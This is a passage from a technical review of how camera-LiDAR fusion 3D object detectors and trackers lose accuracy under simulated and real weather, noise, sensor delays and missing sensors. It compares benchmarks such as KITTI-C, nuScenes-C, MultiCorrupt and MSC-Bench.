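1. **Predict.** A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of each object's position, size, heading and velocity. It moves every object forward as if its velocity were constant. KITTI records ten frames per second, so a car driving at 10 metres per second should be 1 metre further on in the next frame.
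2. **Match.** The tracker scores how well each new box fits each existing track, then picks the combination of pairs with the best total.
3. **Correct.** The filter moves each matched track part of the way from its predicted position to the measured one.
4. **Start and end.** A box without a track can start a new one. A track without a box survives for a few frames, in case something is only hiding the object, and then ends.

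The score for a pair combines appearance and motion:

score = α · appearance + β · [(1 − ρ/l) + IoU]

The appearance term compares the features of the two objects. IoU is the overlap between the new box and the predicted one, ρ is the distance between their centres, and l is the diagonal of the smallest box that contains both. Huang and Hao set β to ten times α.

*DeepFusionMOT* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presents DFMOT, a late-fusion tracker that matches the boxes from its two detectors in four rounds. The first round handles objects that both detectors found, which can start a confirmed track at once. The second handles LiDAR-only boxes. These can continue an existing track, but a new track must match in three consecutive frames before it is confirmed, because detections from a single sensor are more likely to be false. In the third round, objects that only the camera found get a 2D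 track, which the fourth round merges with a 3D track if the two overlap in the image. DFMOT compares positions and overlaps but not appearance.

### What breaks a match

A single miss does little harm, because the tracker uses the car's predicted position for that frame. Several misses in a row can end the track, and the tracker then assigns the car a new identity number when it is detected again. Suppose a tracker drops a track after three consecutive misses. If the detector misses a car in 10% of frames, independently, the chance that it misses the car in any three given frames is 0.1³, or 0.1%. At a miss rate of 40%, the chance is 6.4%. Real misses tend to cluster, for instance while a car is far away, so the true risk is probably higher.

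Missed detections also delay new tracks. If a LiDAR detector finds a car in 90% of frames, DFMOT needs about four frames on average to get the three consecutive matches it requires. At 50%, it needs 14 frames on average, or 1.4 seconds on KITTI.

A displaced box matches its track less well. For a 4-metre car whose new box lies 1 metre beyond the prediction, the motion part of JMODT's score is 1.42 out of a possible 2. At 5 metres the boxes no longer overlap and the motion part drops to 0.46, so a neighbouring car's box may fit better. Even if the match succeeds, the filter moves the track towards the wrong position and may treat the displacement as movement. An error of 1 metre between two KITTI frames adds 10 metres per second to the car's apparent speed, which makes the next prediction less accurate too.

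Corruption can also change an object's appearance feature, for example when a frame blurs or a car drives into shade. This matters little in JMODT, where appearance has a tenth of the weight of motion, and not at all in DFMOT. A tracker that relies more on appearance can confuse two similar cars. Steady fog may do less harm than a sudden change, since it alters the features in both frames.

A tracker can match false alarms to tracks in place of real boxes. When Huang and Hao tested a simpler matching method that treats every box as real, identity switches rose from 2 to 1,169 on the same validation data, and MOTA fell from 86.0% to 64.5%.

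### MOTA and what it measures

Written out, with every count summed over all frames, the formula for MOTA is

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) / true boxes

In an invented example, a recording contains 1,000 true boxes. On clean data, a tracker makes 90 misses, 40 false alarms and 5 identity switches, so its MOTA is 1 − 135/1,000 = 0.865. On corrupted data, it makes 380 misses, 50 false alarms and 20 identity switches, so its MOTA falls to 0.55, which is 0.55 / 0.865 = 0.64 of the clean score. Misses account for 290 of the 315 extra errors and identity switches for only 15, even though switches quadrupled.

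Detection errors also far outnumber identity switches in real results. On KITTI's test set, JMODT made 3,433 misses, 1,244 false alarms and 45 identity switches. A switch counts no more than one missed box in one frame, even though it can give the planner a false history for the tracked car.

MOTA depends little on matching. *Robust Multi-Modality Multi-Object Tracking* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) shows this with mmMOT, a tracker that compares image and point-cloud features to decide which boxes belong to the same object. Zhang and colleagues kept the boxes the same and removed one sensor's features at a time. Identity switches rose from 284 to 368 without images and to 347 without point clouds. Misses and false alarms did not change, and MOTA fell by only about 0.2 points, from 84.77% to 84.53% without images and 84.59% without point clouds.

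Changing the detector has a much larger effect. In *DFR-FastMOT* (Nagy, Khonji and colleagues, 2023), DFMOT's MOTA fell from 87.3% to 57.7% when a weaker image detector replaced the original and the LiDAR detector stayed the same. Detection accuracy fell from 75.4% to 51.5%, while association accuracy, which measures how well boxes are linked over time, fell only from 79.9% to 75.3%. Identity switches dropped from 83 to 65, presumably because a car without a track cannot switch identity.

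### JMODT and DFMOT under corruption

Gao and colleagues ran both trackers on their corrupted KITTI data. On clean data, JMODT has a MOTA of 86.12 and DFMOT has 80.17. The table compares each tracker's retained MOTA with the retained AP of a related detector. JMODT is paired with EPNet, and DFMOT with CLOCs, which uses the same image and LiDAR detectors.

| Corruption | JMODT (deep) | EPNet | DFMOT (late) | CLOCs |
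|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, camera | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Defocus blur, camera | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gaussian noise, camera | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Darkness, camera | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian noise, LiDAR | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Impulse noise, LiDAR | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Rain, both sensors | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Fog, both sensors | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

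DFMOT loses over 40% of its accuracy to blur or pixel noise but only 5% to Gaussian noise on the LiDAR points. JMODT loses between 12% and 19% in each of these cases. Both perform badly in fog, JMODT worse than DFMOT.

The trackers broadly share the weaknesses of the related detectors, but they lose less accuracy to LiDAR noise, probably in part because of the scoring rules. KITTI's tracking evaluation requires an overlap of 0.5 with the true box in the image, while its detection test for cars requires a 3D overlap of 0.7. The noise mostly shifts boxes and rarely removes them, so many boxes that fail the detection test still count as tracked.

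DFMOT's dependence on the camera is harder to explain. Its published rules let LiDAR boxes alone start and continue a track, so bad images should mainly delay new tracks. Yet it retains none of its performance when the images are missing entirely. Nagy and colleagues' swap of image detectors also suggests a heavy dependence, since DFMOT lost 19.9 points of MOTA. Late fusion does not make such a loss inevitable. EagerMOT, another late-fusion tracker, lost only 1.3 points in the same swap, with both trackers using the LiDAR detector Point-GNN. The loss also depends on the replacement detector, since DFMOT lost only 0.3 points when Wang and colleagues switched its image detector to YOLOv3.

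### Delayed and rotated sensors

When Gao and colleagues delayed the LiDAR by 0.3 seconds, both trackers lost about 60% of their MOTA. Delaying the camera by the same amount lowered it by 10% to 20%.

The boxes get their position from the LiDAR, so if the camera lags, each car is still placed where it is now, although the image evidence may no longer match. If the LiDAR lags, the boxes show where the cars were 0.3 seconds ago. A car ahead that keeps the same speed as the test vehicle hardly moves relative to the sensors, so its box stays nearly correct, but the box of an oncoming car can be several metres out of place.

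If the LiDAR delay leaves a box too far from the car's current position to match it, MOTA counts both a miss and a false alarm. A drop to 0.4 of JMODT's clean score is a loss of about 52 points, which requires only 26% of the true boxes to be missed this way if identity switches stay rare. The delay need not affect how the tracker links boxes between frames, because every point cloud is equally late and the car still appears to move smoothly. A LiDAR-only tracker would also output old positions, so the test does not show how much of the loss comes from the mismatch between the sensors. Delaying both sensors equally would separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the old positions.

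The rotation tests help show whether a rotated LiDAR ruins the fusion or only moves the boxes beyond the scoring limit, which the detector results left open. When the LiDAR was rotated about the most damaging axis by 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees, EPNet kept 45%, 9% and 0% of its AP. JMODT, which uses the same underlying detector, kept 93%, 54% and 0% of its MOTA.

The looser overlap rule fits these numbers well if the rotation is sideways. A box keeps half its overlap if it shifts by less than a third of its width. The three angles shift a projected box by about 6, 13 and 25 pixels. For the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide, these shifts stay within this limit out to more than 60 metres, about 34 metres and 17 metres respectively. EPNet evidently still finds most cars at half a degree, so much of its loss in the detection test must come from the strict threshold.

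### FutrTrack with a sensor missing

FutrTrack, a more recent tracker, uses a transformer network that takes boxes from an existing detector and looks up camera and LiDAR features on a shared bird's-eye-view grid. The network then outputs new boxes with identities and discards tracks with low confidence. *FutrTrack* (Teye, Maoz and Rottmann, 2025) tests the tracker on nuScenes with parts of its input removed. It reports AMOTA, which averages a version of MOTA over different recall levels.

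| Missing input | AMOTA | Retained | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.759 | 1 | 0.46 m |
| Back-left camera | 0.681 | 0.90 | 0.55 m |
| Back camera | 0.647 | 0.85 | 0.59 m |
| Front camera | 0.642 | 0.85 | 0.58 m |
| LiDAR | 0.568 | 0.75 | 0.68 m |

These losses are smaller than a real sensor failure would cause, because only the tracker lost the data, while the detector that supplied its boxes kept all its sensors. The comparison also makes losing camera data look less harmful relative to losing LiDAR data, since Teye and colleagues removed one of six cameras but the whole LiDAR.

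Even so, losing just the front camera lowers the tracking score by 0.117, a surprisingly large drop. All six cameras together add only 0.021 over a related LiDAR-only tracker from the same group, which scores 0.738 with boxes from the same camera-LiDAR detector. The lost information can hardly explain that drop, so the missing input itself probably disrupts the trained network. mmMOT avoids this problem because it leaves the detector's boxes in place and is trained to match objects from either sensor alone.

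### Other tracking tests

There is little evidence on how fusion trackers perform with corrupted data. For weather, noise and blur, it comes mainly from Gao and colleagues, who tested two systems on one dataset with simulated corruptions. They report only MOTA, so readers can't tell how many cars the trackers lost and how many they assigned a new identity. Most recent studies of tracking in bad conditions use a single sensor or a different kind of vehicle.

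Two drone studies trace most of the loss in tracking accuracy to missed detections. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, tracked small drones with a camera and found that fog hurt tracking mainly by causing missed detections. *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026), a benchmark filmed from fast-moving drones, attributes its low MOTA scores to frequent detection failures, and the drop in a separate identity score to identity switches and broken tracks.

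LiDAR tests that track one chosen object at a time give less reliable evidence. In *Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025), simulated rain on nuScenes lowers the tracker MMTrack's score on cars from 57.2 to 27.4 in the lightest rain and to 27.2 in the heaviest. The drop is nearly the same at both levels, which resembles the fixed loss that Li and colleagues suspected their rain simulator caused in LiDAR detectors.

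*Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (Xu, Hedemalm and colleagues, 2026) compares three trackers in real weather on TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from trucks. All three used the same boxes from the LiDAR detector CenterPoint. The table gives their AMOTA in per cent.

| Weather | CenterPoint's own tracker | MCTrack | RadarMOT (adds radar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 36.0 | 41.4 | 46.0 |
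| Rain | 20.9 | 18.3 | 26.1 |
| Fog | 22.3 | 17.3 | 27.6 |
| Snow | 16.2 | 20.0 | 17.8 |

The method of matching boxes to tracks still makes some difference when the boxes are poor. Given the same boxes, MCTrack beats CenterPoint's tracker by 5.4 points in clear weather but trails it by 5.0 in fog. Xu and colleagues found that matching by distance recovered more objects than MCTrack's method but caused more identity switches. RadarMOT uses radar points to continue a track when the detector misses the object, which helps in rain and fog but not in snow.

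The weather categories contain different drives, so weather alone may not explain the drop. Darkness gives a LiDAR no advantage, yet MCTrack scores higher in the dark (49.4) than in clear weather, so traffic, distance and speed must also differ between the recordings.

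## Which corruptions cost the most accuracy, in simulation and in real weather

Each of the main benchmarks has a different worst corruption. Fog lowers accuracy the most in Gao and colleagues' tests, snow on KITTI-C, faulty motion compensation on nuScenes-C, missing LiDAR beams in MultiCorrupt, and paired camera and LiDAR faults in MSC-Bench. Much of the difference comes from which corruptions the experimenters included and how strong they made them, and some comes from simulators that produce odd results on particular datasets.

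### The ranking within each benchmark

The table sorts corruptions by retained accuracy, averaged over the fusion systems in each benchmark. The MSC-Bench row leaves out BEVFusion, whose scores there look unreliable.

| Benchmark | Below 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, KITTI | Fog 0.29 | Rotated LiDAR 0.64, rain 0.72, pixel noise 0.74, blur 0.79–0.80 | Darkness 0.83, Gaussian point noise 0.88 | Impulse point noise 0.94, brightness 0.96, distortion 0.96 |
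| KITTI-C (AP) | Snow 0.41, rain 0.46, spatial misalignment 0.46, sheared objects 0.52, fog 0.53 | Moving object 0.62 | Rescaled objects 0.82, Gaussian point noise 0.85, sunlight 0.89 | Motion blur 0.92, Gaussian pixel noise 0.96, thinned points 0.99 |
| nuScenes-C (mAP) | Motion compensation 0.35, lost field of view 0.39 | Temporal misalignment 0.73, moving object 0.74 | Fog 0.81, Gaussian point noise 0.88, sunlight 0.89, snow 0.90 | Gaussian pixel noise 0.92, motion blur 0.93, rain 0.95 |
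| MultiCorrupt (NDS) | None | Fewer beams 0.69, spatial misalignment 0.73, fog 0.73, temporal misalignment 0.77, snow 0.78 | Jitter 0.84, thinned points 0.88 | Missing cameras 0.95, darkness 0.96, brightness 0.97 |
| MSC-Bench (NDS) | Fewer beams plus a camera fault 0.39–0.40, fewer beams 0.48, other pairs 0.51–0.53 | Incomplete echo 0.60, crosstalk 0.64, lost frames 0.67, dead cameras 0.68, spatial misalignment 0.73, snow 0.75, fog 0.76 | Temporal misalignment 0.83, jitter 0.85 | None |

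In Gao and colleagues' tests, fog is the only weather, noise or blur corruption that clearly lowers accuracy more than the others. Rain ranks second largely because of the two depth-completion networks, which retain 0.56 and 0.62 of their accuracy in it. The three detectors and two trackers retain 0.37 of their accuracy in fog. In rain they retain 0.77, about the same as under blur and pixel noise (0.74 to 0.76). Gao and colleagues report an overall average of 0.67, but the mean of their seven systems' averages is 0.79.

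Results are more consistent across benchmarks for the mild corruptions. Brighter images reduce accuracy by about 4% or less in both benchmarks that test them. In MultiCorrupt, the three camera corruptions are the three mildest because the detectors it tests rely little on images.

### What the experimenters included, and how strongly

A benchmark's ranking covers only the corruptions it includes. Dong and colleagues excluded field-of-view loss and motion compensation from KITTI-C, because KITTI detectors usually cover only the area ahead of the car and the dataset lacks localisation data for each frame. These are the two most damaging corruptions on nuScenes-C, and their absence is part of the reason weather ranks as the most damaging on KITTI-C. Gao and colleagues likewise left broken LiDAR beams for future work.

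The severity settings for these two corruptions also explain much of their rank. For lost field of view, the five levels in nuScenes-C leave the LiDAR with 210 to 90 degrees of coverage, an average of 42% of the full circle. The three fusion detectors retain 37% to 41% of their mAP, which is close to the share of the surroundings that the LiDAR still covers.

The motion compensation corruption adds Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10, to the rotation matrix of the car's recorded pose. An error of that size in one entry of the matrix moves a point 50 metres away by about 1 to 5 metres. Errors this large can easily ruin a point cloud, and smaller ones might rank much lower among the corruptions in lost accuracy.

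A separate group's tests on a smaller set of corruptions support ranking missing LiDAR beams among the most damaging. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) tested six fusion detectors on nuScenes with each corruption at its strongest level. On average, the detectors kept 26% of their mAP when only every eighth LiDAR beam remained, compared with 85% when all six cameras went dead.

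Detectors kept 79% of their accuracy in simulated low light, so dark images did more harm on average than missing images. The gap is widest for MoME, a detector designed to rely on whichever sensor works best. Its mAP falls from 72.1 to 63.8 without cameras and to 44.6 in low light. Darkness does little harm in MultiCorrupt, where detectors keep 96% of their NDS, so the loss depends on the strength and type of the simulated darkness.

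### Doubtful scores in MSC-Bench

The BEVFusion scores in MSC-Bench cannot support Hao and colleagues' conclusion that fusion detectors lose the most accuracy when both sensors fail at once. The table shows BEVFusion's retained NDS under a LiDAR fault alone and under the same fault combined with a camera fault.

| LiDAR fault | Alone | With dead cameras | With lost camera frames |
|---|---|---|---|
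| Fewer beams | 0.3025 | 0.3025 | 0.3025 |
| Crosstalk | 0.4414 | 0.4414 | 0.4415 |
| Incomplete echo | 0.4529 | 0.4530 | 0.4529 |

Dead cameras alone lower BEVFusion to 0.64, so they should make some difference when the LiDAR is also faulty. BEVFusion most likely received no usable images in any of these nine tests, including the three that supposedly left the cameras clean. Other results support this explanation. BEVFusion retains only 0.30 in MSC-Bench but 0.68 in MultiCorrupt, even though MSC-Bench removes fewer LiDAR beams. Even the harsher "cross-sensor" corruption in *Robo3D* left LiDAR-only detectors with at least 0.46.

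The camera-fault results are suspect for other detectors too. In MSC-Bench, TransFusion loses 28% of its NDS whether two, four or five cameras are dead. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it lost only about 4% of its mAP with five of six cameras missing, even though mAP normally falls faster than NDS. A shared problem in preparing the data could explain the difference. Hao and colleagues write that single faults such as dead cameras and incomplete echoes have minimal effects, but their own scores show losses of 26% to 55% for these two faults.

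The results for CMT, DeepInteraction and IS-Fusion support the claim about combined faults better. CMT retains 0.72 with dead cameras, 0.65 with fewer beams and 0.48 with both. The combined loss is large but smaller than the sum of the two separate losses, whereas in snow several detectors lose more than the sum. In SparseFusion, adding dead cameras to LiDAR with fewer beams raises the score slightly, from 0.41 to 0.42.

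### How the selection changes an average

MSC-Bench includes all five detectors from the original MultiCorrupt study. The two benchmarks also share five corruptions (fog, snow, jitter, spatial misalignment and temporal misalignment) with the same settings, so the effect of the selection of corruptions can be separated from that of the detectors. The table gives average retained NDS.

| Detector | MSC-Bench, all 16 | MultiCorrupt, all 10 | MSC-Bench, shared 5 | MultiCorrupt, shared 5 |
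|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TransFusion | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| SparseFusion | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| BEVFusion | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On the corruptions that MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench share, four of the five detectors have almost the same average in both benchmarks. DeepInteraction's averages differ because it retains 0.58 of its accuracy in MultiCorrupt's fog and 0.75 in MSC-Bench's. The averages over all corruptions are 0.2 to 0.3 apart because 11 of the 16 corruptions in MSC-Bench involve missing data or crosstalk, and six of those combine two faults. BEVFusion ranks third in MultiCorrupt and last in MSC-Bench, although its scores on the shared corruptions barely differ.

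A few extreme corruptions can also account for much of the average loss across a long list. On nuScenes-C, BEVFusion retains 0.89 of its mAP averaged over 27 corruptions. Lost field of view and motion compensation account for 41% of its total loss, and without these two the average rises to 0.93. An overall average is therefore a poor predictor of a detector's accuracy on the road unless the benchmark includes each corruption about as often as it occurs in real driving.

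The ranking of corruptions can also depend on the accuracy measure. On nuScenes-C, FUTR3D retains 0.41 of its uncorrupted mAP with a reduced field of view and 0.50 with faulty motion compensation. The order reverses for NDS, where it retains 0.67 with a reduced field of view and 0.58 with faulty motion compensation, because a reduced field of view hides objects but leaves the remaining boxes fairly accurate.

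### How much of the fog result is density

Gao and colleagues simulate fog with visibility of 104, 80 and 51 metres, while MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench use 300, 150 and 50 metres. At the mildest level, about 42% of the light from a car 30 metres away reaches the camera in Gao and colleagues' fog, compared with about 74% in the other two.

Hao and colleagues observed that detectors stay stable in the two thinner fogs and lose accuracy sharply at 50 metres. Their average for BEVFusion is 0.75, so its three scores add up to about 2.26. If it retains 0.95 at each of the milder levels, the score at 50 metres must be about

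2.26 − 0.95 − 0.95 = 0.36

which is close to the 0.37 that Gao and colleagues' detectors and trackers retain on average. The comparison is rough, since the two benchmarks use different datasets, detectors and accuracy measures, but it suggests that density explains a large part of the gap. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a synthetic driving dataset with several fog densities, likewise calls for comparing methods at each density instead of averaging over them.

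EPNet's results fit this account. It retains 0.35 of its accuracy in Gao and colleagues' fog and 0.54 in KITTI-C's fog, where visibility in the point cloud ranges from 600 down to 50 metres.

Fog density is probably not the only cause, because some detectors do well even in fog the experimenters call heavy. In Huang and colleagues' KITTI tests, three of the four fusion designs with the same backbone keep 87% to 92% of their AP at the higher fog level, and the voxel design keeps 55%. Huang and colleagues follow the simulation methods of Dong and colleagues, whose image fog does not vary with distance. Gao and colleagues use a physical fog model for images and a different simulator for point clouds. None of these studies compared the two simulation approaches at equal visibility.

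### Why rain and snow look so bad on KITTI

Rain and snow halve the scores of fusion detectors on KITTI-C, but rain lowers their scores by only 2% to 9% on nuScenes-C, even though both use the same rainfall rates, 0.2 to 7.3 millimetres per hour. Gao and colleagues simulate much heavier rain, 10 to 50 millimetres per hour, yet EPNet keeps 71% of its accuracy in their rain and only 44% in the lighter rain of KITTI-C.

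The similar losses in simulated rain and snow appear to come from the LiDAR simulator. Dong and colleagues use LISA to simulate both on KITTI, and the scores of all six LiDAR-only detectors differ by at most 1.1 AP points between the two. Rain and snow particles are so different that the scores should not match this closely.

Huang and colleagues also found that heavy rain lowers accuracy barely more than light rain does. When they added rain only to the point cloud, going from light to heavy rain lowered the AP of their four matched designs by at most 0.16 points. The BEV design, for example, fell from 82.45 in clear weather to 54.99 in light rain and 54.83 in heavy rain.

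Li and colleagues saw the same fixed loss in LiDAR detectors and suspected that it came from KITTI points with a recorded intensity of zero. LISA deletes points whose echo is too weak, so it may remove these points in even the lightest rain. The KITTI-C results support this suspicion. In rain, SECOND's AP falls from 81.6 to 52.6 for cars but only from 51.1 to 50.3 for pedestrians. Pedestrians return far fewer points than cars, so real rain that cut the AP for cars by a third would probably not leave the AP for pedestrians almost unchanged.

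Some of the fog results look equally odd. PointPillars' pedestrian AP drops from 51.4 to an average of 0.05 across five fog levels. Even if it detected nothing in the four denser fogs, its AP in the thinnest, with 600-metre visibility, could be at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. In fog that thin, about 74% of the laser energy remains after the round trip to a pedestrian 30 metres away. On Waymo-C, TransFusion's score falls from 60.2 to 0.8 in fog, so by the same calculation it could score at most about 4 in the thinnest fog. Losses this large probably come from the simulation or how it interacts with the dataset.

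Snow is harder to compare between KITTI-C and nuScenes-C because Dong and colleagues switched to Hahner and colleagues' snowfall simulator for nuScenes. The difference between snow scores of 0.41 and 0.90 may therefore come from the simulator as much as from the detectors or the data.

### Does rain in the training data protect nuScenes detectors?

Dong and colleagues offer another explanation for why weather corruptions reduce accuracy only slightly on nuScenes. Its training data include bad weather such as rain, so detectors may have learned to cope with it. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) notes that KITTI, by contrast, was recorded in clear weather.

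The choice of training data seems to affect how much accuracy a detector loses in real rain. Xie and colleagues trained the camera-only detector FCOS3D on dry nuScenes scenes, and its mAP fell by 28% in real rain. Dong and colleagues tested an FCOS3D trained on the whole dataset, and its mAP was only 3% lower in rainy scenes than in sunny ones.

Yet the same fully trained detector loses 46% of its mAP in simulated rain, and BEVFormer, trained on the same data, loses 40%. Training on real rain evidently does not prepare detectors for simulated rain in images, so it cannot be the main reason why fusion detectors tolerate simulated weather on nuScenes. Fusion detectors also handle simulated snow well on nuScenes, although Li and colleagues' overview of datasets lists no snow for it. The stronger reasons are probably the simulator and how little TransFusion and BEVFusion rely on images.

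Waymo's recordings also include rain, but TransFusion retains 0.62 of its accuracy in rain on Waymo-C, compared with 0.98 on nuScenes-C. This is weak evidence against the training explanation, because Dong and colleagues trained their Waymo detectors on a subset of the data that may have contained little rain.

### Two checks of simulated weather

To test how realistic their simulated fog and rain were, Gao and colleagues trained fusion networks to tell real foggy or rainy scenes from clear ones, then ran them on the simulated scenes. The networks classified 98.6% of the simulated fog and 98.0% of the simulated rain as bad weather. Real and simulated weather were also close together in a plot of the networks' internal features.

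This shows that the simulated scenes share at least one visible sign of bad weather with real ones, perhaps a grey haze or a loss of contrast. A classifier could use that sign alone to identify the weather correctly, even if the simulated fog hid near and distant cars equally, or if 50-metre fog in the simulator matched 150-metre fog on the road. The feature plot has the same weakness, because its features come from networks trained to recognise weather, not cars.

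A stricter check would be to train a classifier to distinguish real fog from simulated fog. Even if the classifier did no better than guessing, researchers would still need to compare how much accuracy a detector loses in each to learn whether the simulation predicts accuracy in real fog.

Dong and colleagues came closer to this by scoring detectors on real rainy and night scenes in nuScenes. The table shows mAP in simulated rain as a fraction of mAP on clean data, mAP in real rain as a fraction of mAP in sunny scenes, and mAP at night as a fraction of mAP in daytime.

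| Detector | Simulated rain | Real rain | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| PointPillars (LiDAR only) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| FCOS3D (camera only) | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.60 | 1.07 | 0.51 |
| FUTR3D (fusion) | 0.91 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| TransFusion (fusion) | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| BEVFusion (fusion) | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.58 |

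They conclude that real and simulated rain give largely consistent results, except for camera-only detectors, and that the order of the detectors stays the same. But for LiDAR and fusion detectors, the results mostly agree that rain does little harm, which does not test whether a simulator can predict a large loss. Simulated rain harms camera-only detectors far more than the real rain in nuScenes does. FUTR3D, the fusion detector most sensitive to images, therefore also looks worse in simulation than in the real rain.

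The comparison also includes no real snow or fog, so the most disputed cases remain unresolved. The rainy scenes show different traffic from the sunny ones, which may be why some detectors do better in rain.

Most of the fusion detectors' accuracy loss at night probably comes from differences between the scenes other than darkness, such as which objects appear and where. Darkness hardly affects LiDAR, yet the LiDAR-only CenterPoint loses 45% of its mAP at night, slightly more than any of the three fusion detectors.

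*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) found that image detectors that scored better on simulated corruptions also tended to be more robust to real rain, snow and fog. This suggests that simulation can help choose between camera models, but it doesn't show that simulation predicts how much accuracy they will lose or how a fused system will behave.

### Fusion detectors in real fog and snow

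Real bad weather is scarce in driving datasets. The best-known bad-weather dataset is Seeing Through Fog, released in 2020. According to Princeton University's *Adverse Weather Driving Datasets*, it contains 12,000 samples from more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe, in conditions including fog, snow and rain, and another 1,500 from a fog chamber. The car carried a colour camera, LiDAR, radar and two kinds of infrared camera. Li and colleagues' overview lists about 7,000 frames each for two other bad-weather datasets, Boreas and the Canadian CADC, compared with 400,000 for nuScenes.

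Dong and colleagues point out that these small datasets also come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the large training sets. If a detector trained on nuScenes does badly on Seeing Through Fog, the cause may be the fog, the unfamiliar LiDAR or the streets. Weikert, Steup and Mostaghim (2024) instead added weather labels to real frames in widely used public datasets and found that weather strongly affected a 3D detector. Labelling existing recordings reduces the mismatch between training and test data, but traffic still varies with the weather.

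Real fog can also be denser than most simulated fog. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) evaluated a fusion method on KITTI-C and then on 442 real fog samples from Seeing Through Fog. The real fog in that dataset has visibility between 20 and 100 metres, and only the densest of MultiCorrupt's three fog levels falls within that range. A detector's average in MultiCorrupt therefore poorly predicts its accuracy in such fog, even if the simulation is perfect.

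Palladin, Dietze and colleagues (2025) give the clearest numbers for fusion in real fog and snow. In *SAMFusion*, they used the adverse-weather recordings to test a detector that combines an ordinary camera, a LiDAR, a radar and a gated camera. A gated camera flashes near-infrared light and records only the light that returns from a chosen range of distances, which excludes most of the glare from nearby fog.

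SAMFusion's largest gains were for pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away, where its AP was higher than the next best method's by 17.2 points in dense fog and 15.6 points in heavy snow. Distant pedestrians return few laser points even in clear weather, so it makes sense that extra sensors help most there. These gains compare detectors in the same weather, so they do not measure how much the weather itself lowers accuracy. Palladin and colleagues also changed both the sensors and the network, so the gains do not show how much each change contributed.

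Their explanation of why earlier designs are weak is consistent with the simulated tests. Many fusion detectors create object proposals from the LiDAR alone and also use LiDAR distances to place image features. When fog or snow damages the point cloud, both steps become less accurate, even if the image still shows a pedestrian.

Weather can also affect one part of an image more than another, for example when snow or dirt sticks to part of a lens. *RAF* (2026), which presents a camera-LiDAR-radar detector, identifies this uneven blocking as a gap in earlier fusion methods for bad weather. Snow and fog simulators that assume a clean lens omit it. The strongest "rain lens" setting in Dong, Thakkar and colleagues' suite, which adds haze, droplets and smears to all six images, lowers BEVFusion's mAP from 69.2 to 60.0, a larger drop than switching every camera off causes.

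They also tested BEVFusion, without retraining it, on 200 frames they recorded from a car with one forward camera and a 32-beam LiDAR. Its mAP was 32.9 by day and 24.1 in the evening, a loss of 27%, compared with 15% in their strongest simulated low light. The real-world test is small and didn't include a LiDAR-only detector. The nuScenes results show that this comparison is needed to separate the effect of darkness from that of different traffic.

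Xu and colleagues' tracking results on TruckScenes suggest that real rain can do more harm than it does on nuScenes. CenterPoint's own tracker kept only 58% of its clear-weather score in rain, although the rainy and clear drives differ in more than the weather.

A fog chamber can avoid this problem because experimenters can change the fog while keeping the objects and sensors in place. The chamber samples in Seeing Through Fog could therefore be used to compare how much accuracy a detector loses in simulated fog, added to a clear recording, and in chamber fog of the same known visibility, recorded with the same scene. ScatterNeRF, a newer chamber dataset listed by Princeton University, includes several fog densities and precise laser scans of the scene, but it is designed to test depth reconstruction, not object detection.

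## What repairs reduce the loss, and what they show about its causes

If changing one part of a detector restores most of the accuracy lost to corruption, the corrupted data still contained the necessary information and that part failed to use it. This inference is safest when the detector was not trained on that corruption, because a network trained on simulated snow may only learn features specific to the simulator. Repairs should also be compared by the share of accuracy lost, because a detector that is more accurate on clean data scores higher on corrupted data even if it loses the same share.

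### Training on corrupted data

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the detector MVX-Net on their own simulated faults, the same ones they tested it on. The fraction of its clean mAP that it retained on faulty data rose from 0.63 to 0.69 on average, but its clean mAP fell from 61.0 to 59.4, so its average mAP on faulty data rose only from about 38 to 41. The training did not help with LiDAR faults.

Standard data augmentation, which varies the training data without imitating a particular fault, helps even less. Dong, Kang and colleagues tested it and found little gain.

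Training on a specific corruption can work very well if the corrupted data still show the objects. In the *RayD3D* experiments, snow left the objects visible in the data, but dead cameras did not. A LiDAR with a reduced field of view is an intermediate case, because the cameras still cover its blind sector. Ding and colleagues report mAP for detectors trained with and without this fault. MetaBEV is designed for missing sensors.

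| Detector | 180°, unseen | 180°, seen | 120°, unseen | 120°, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 29.2 | 29.3 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| BEVFusion | 31.0 | 46.4 | 22.0 | 41.5 |
| MetaBEV | 31.9 | 47.8 | 23.3 | 42.7 |
| Ding and colleagues' own | 36.9 | 49.6 | 29.6 | 45.2 |

BEVFusion nearly doubles its score at 120 degrees. A rough calculation suggests that it then uses most of what the cameras offer. The full detector scores 68.5 and a camera-only version about 35.6, so a detector with LiDAR in one third of its surroundings and only cameras in the rest should reach about

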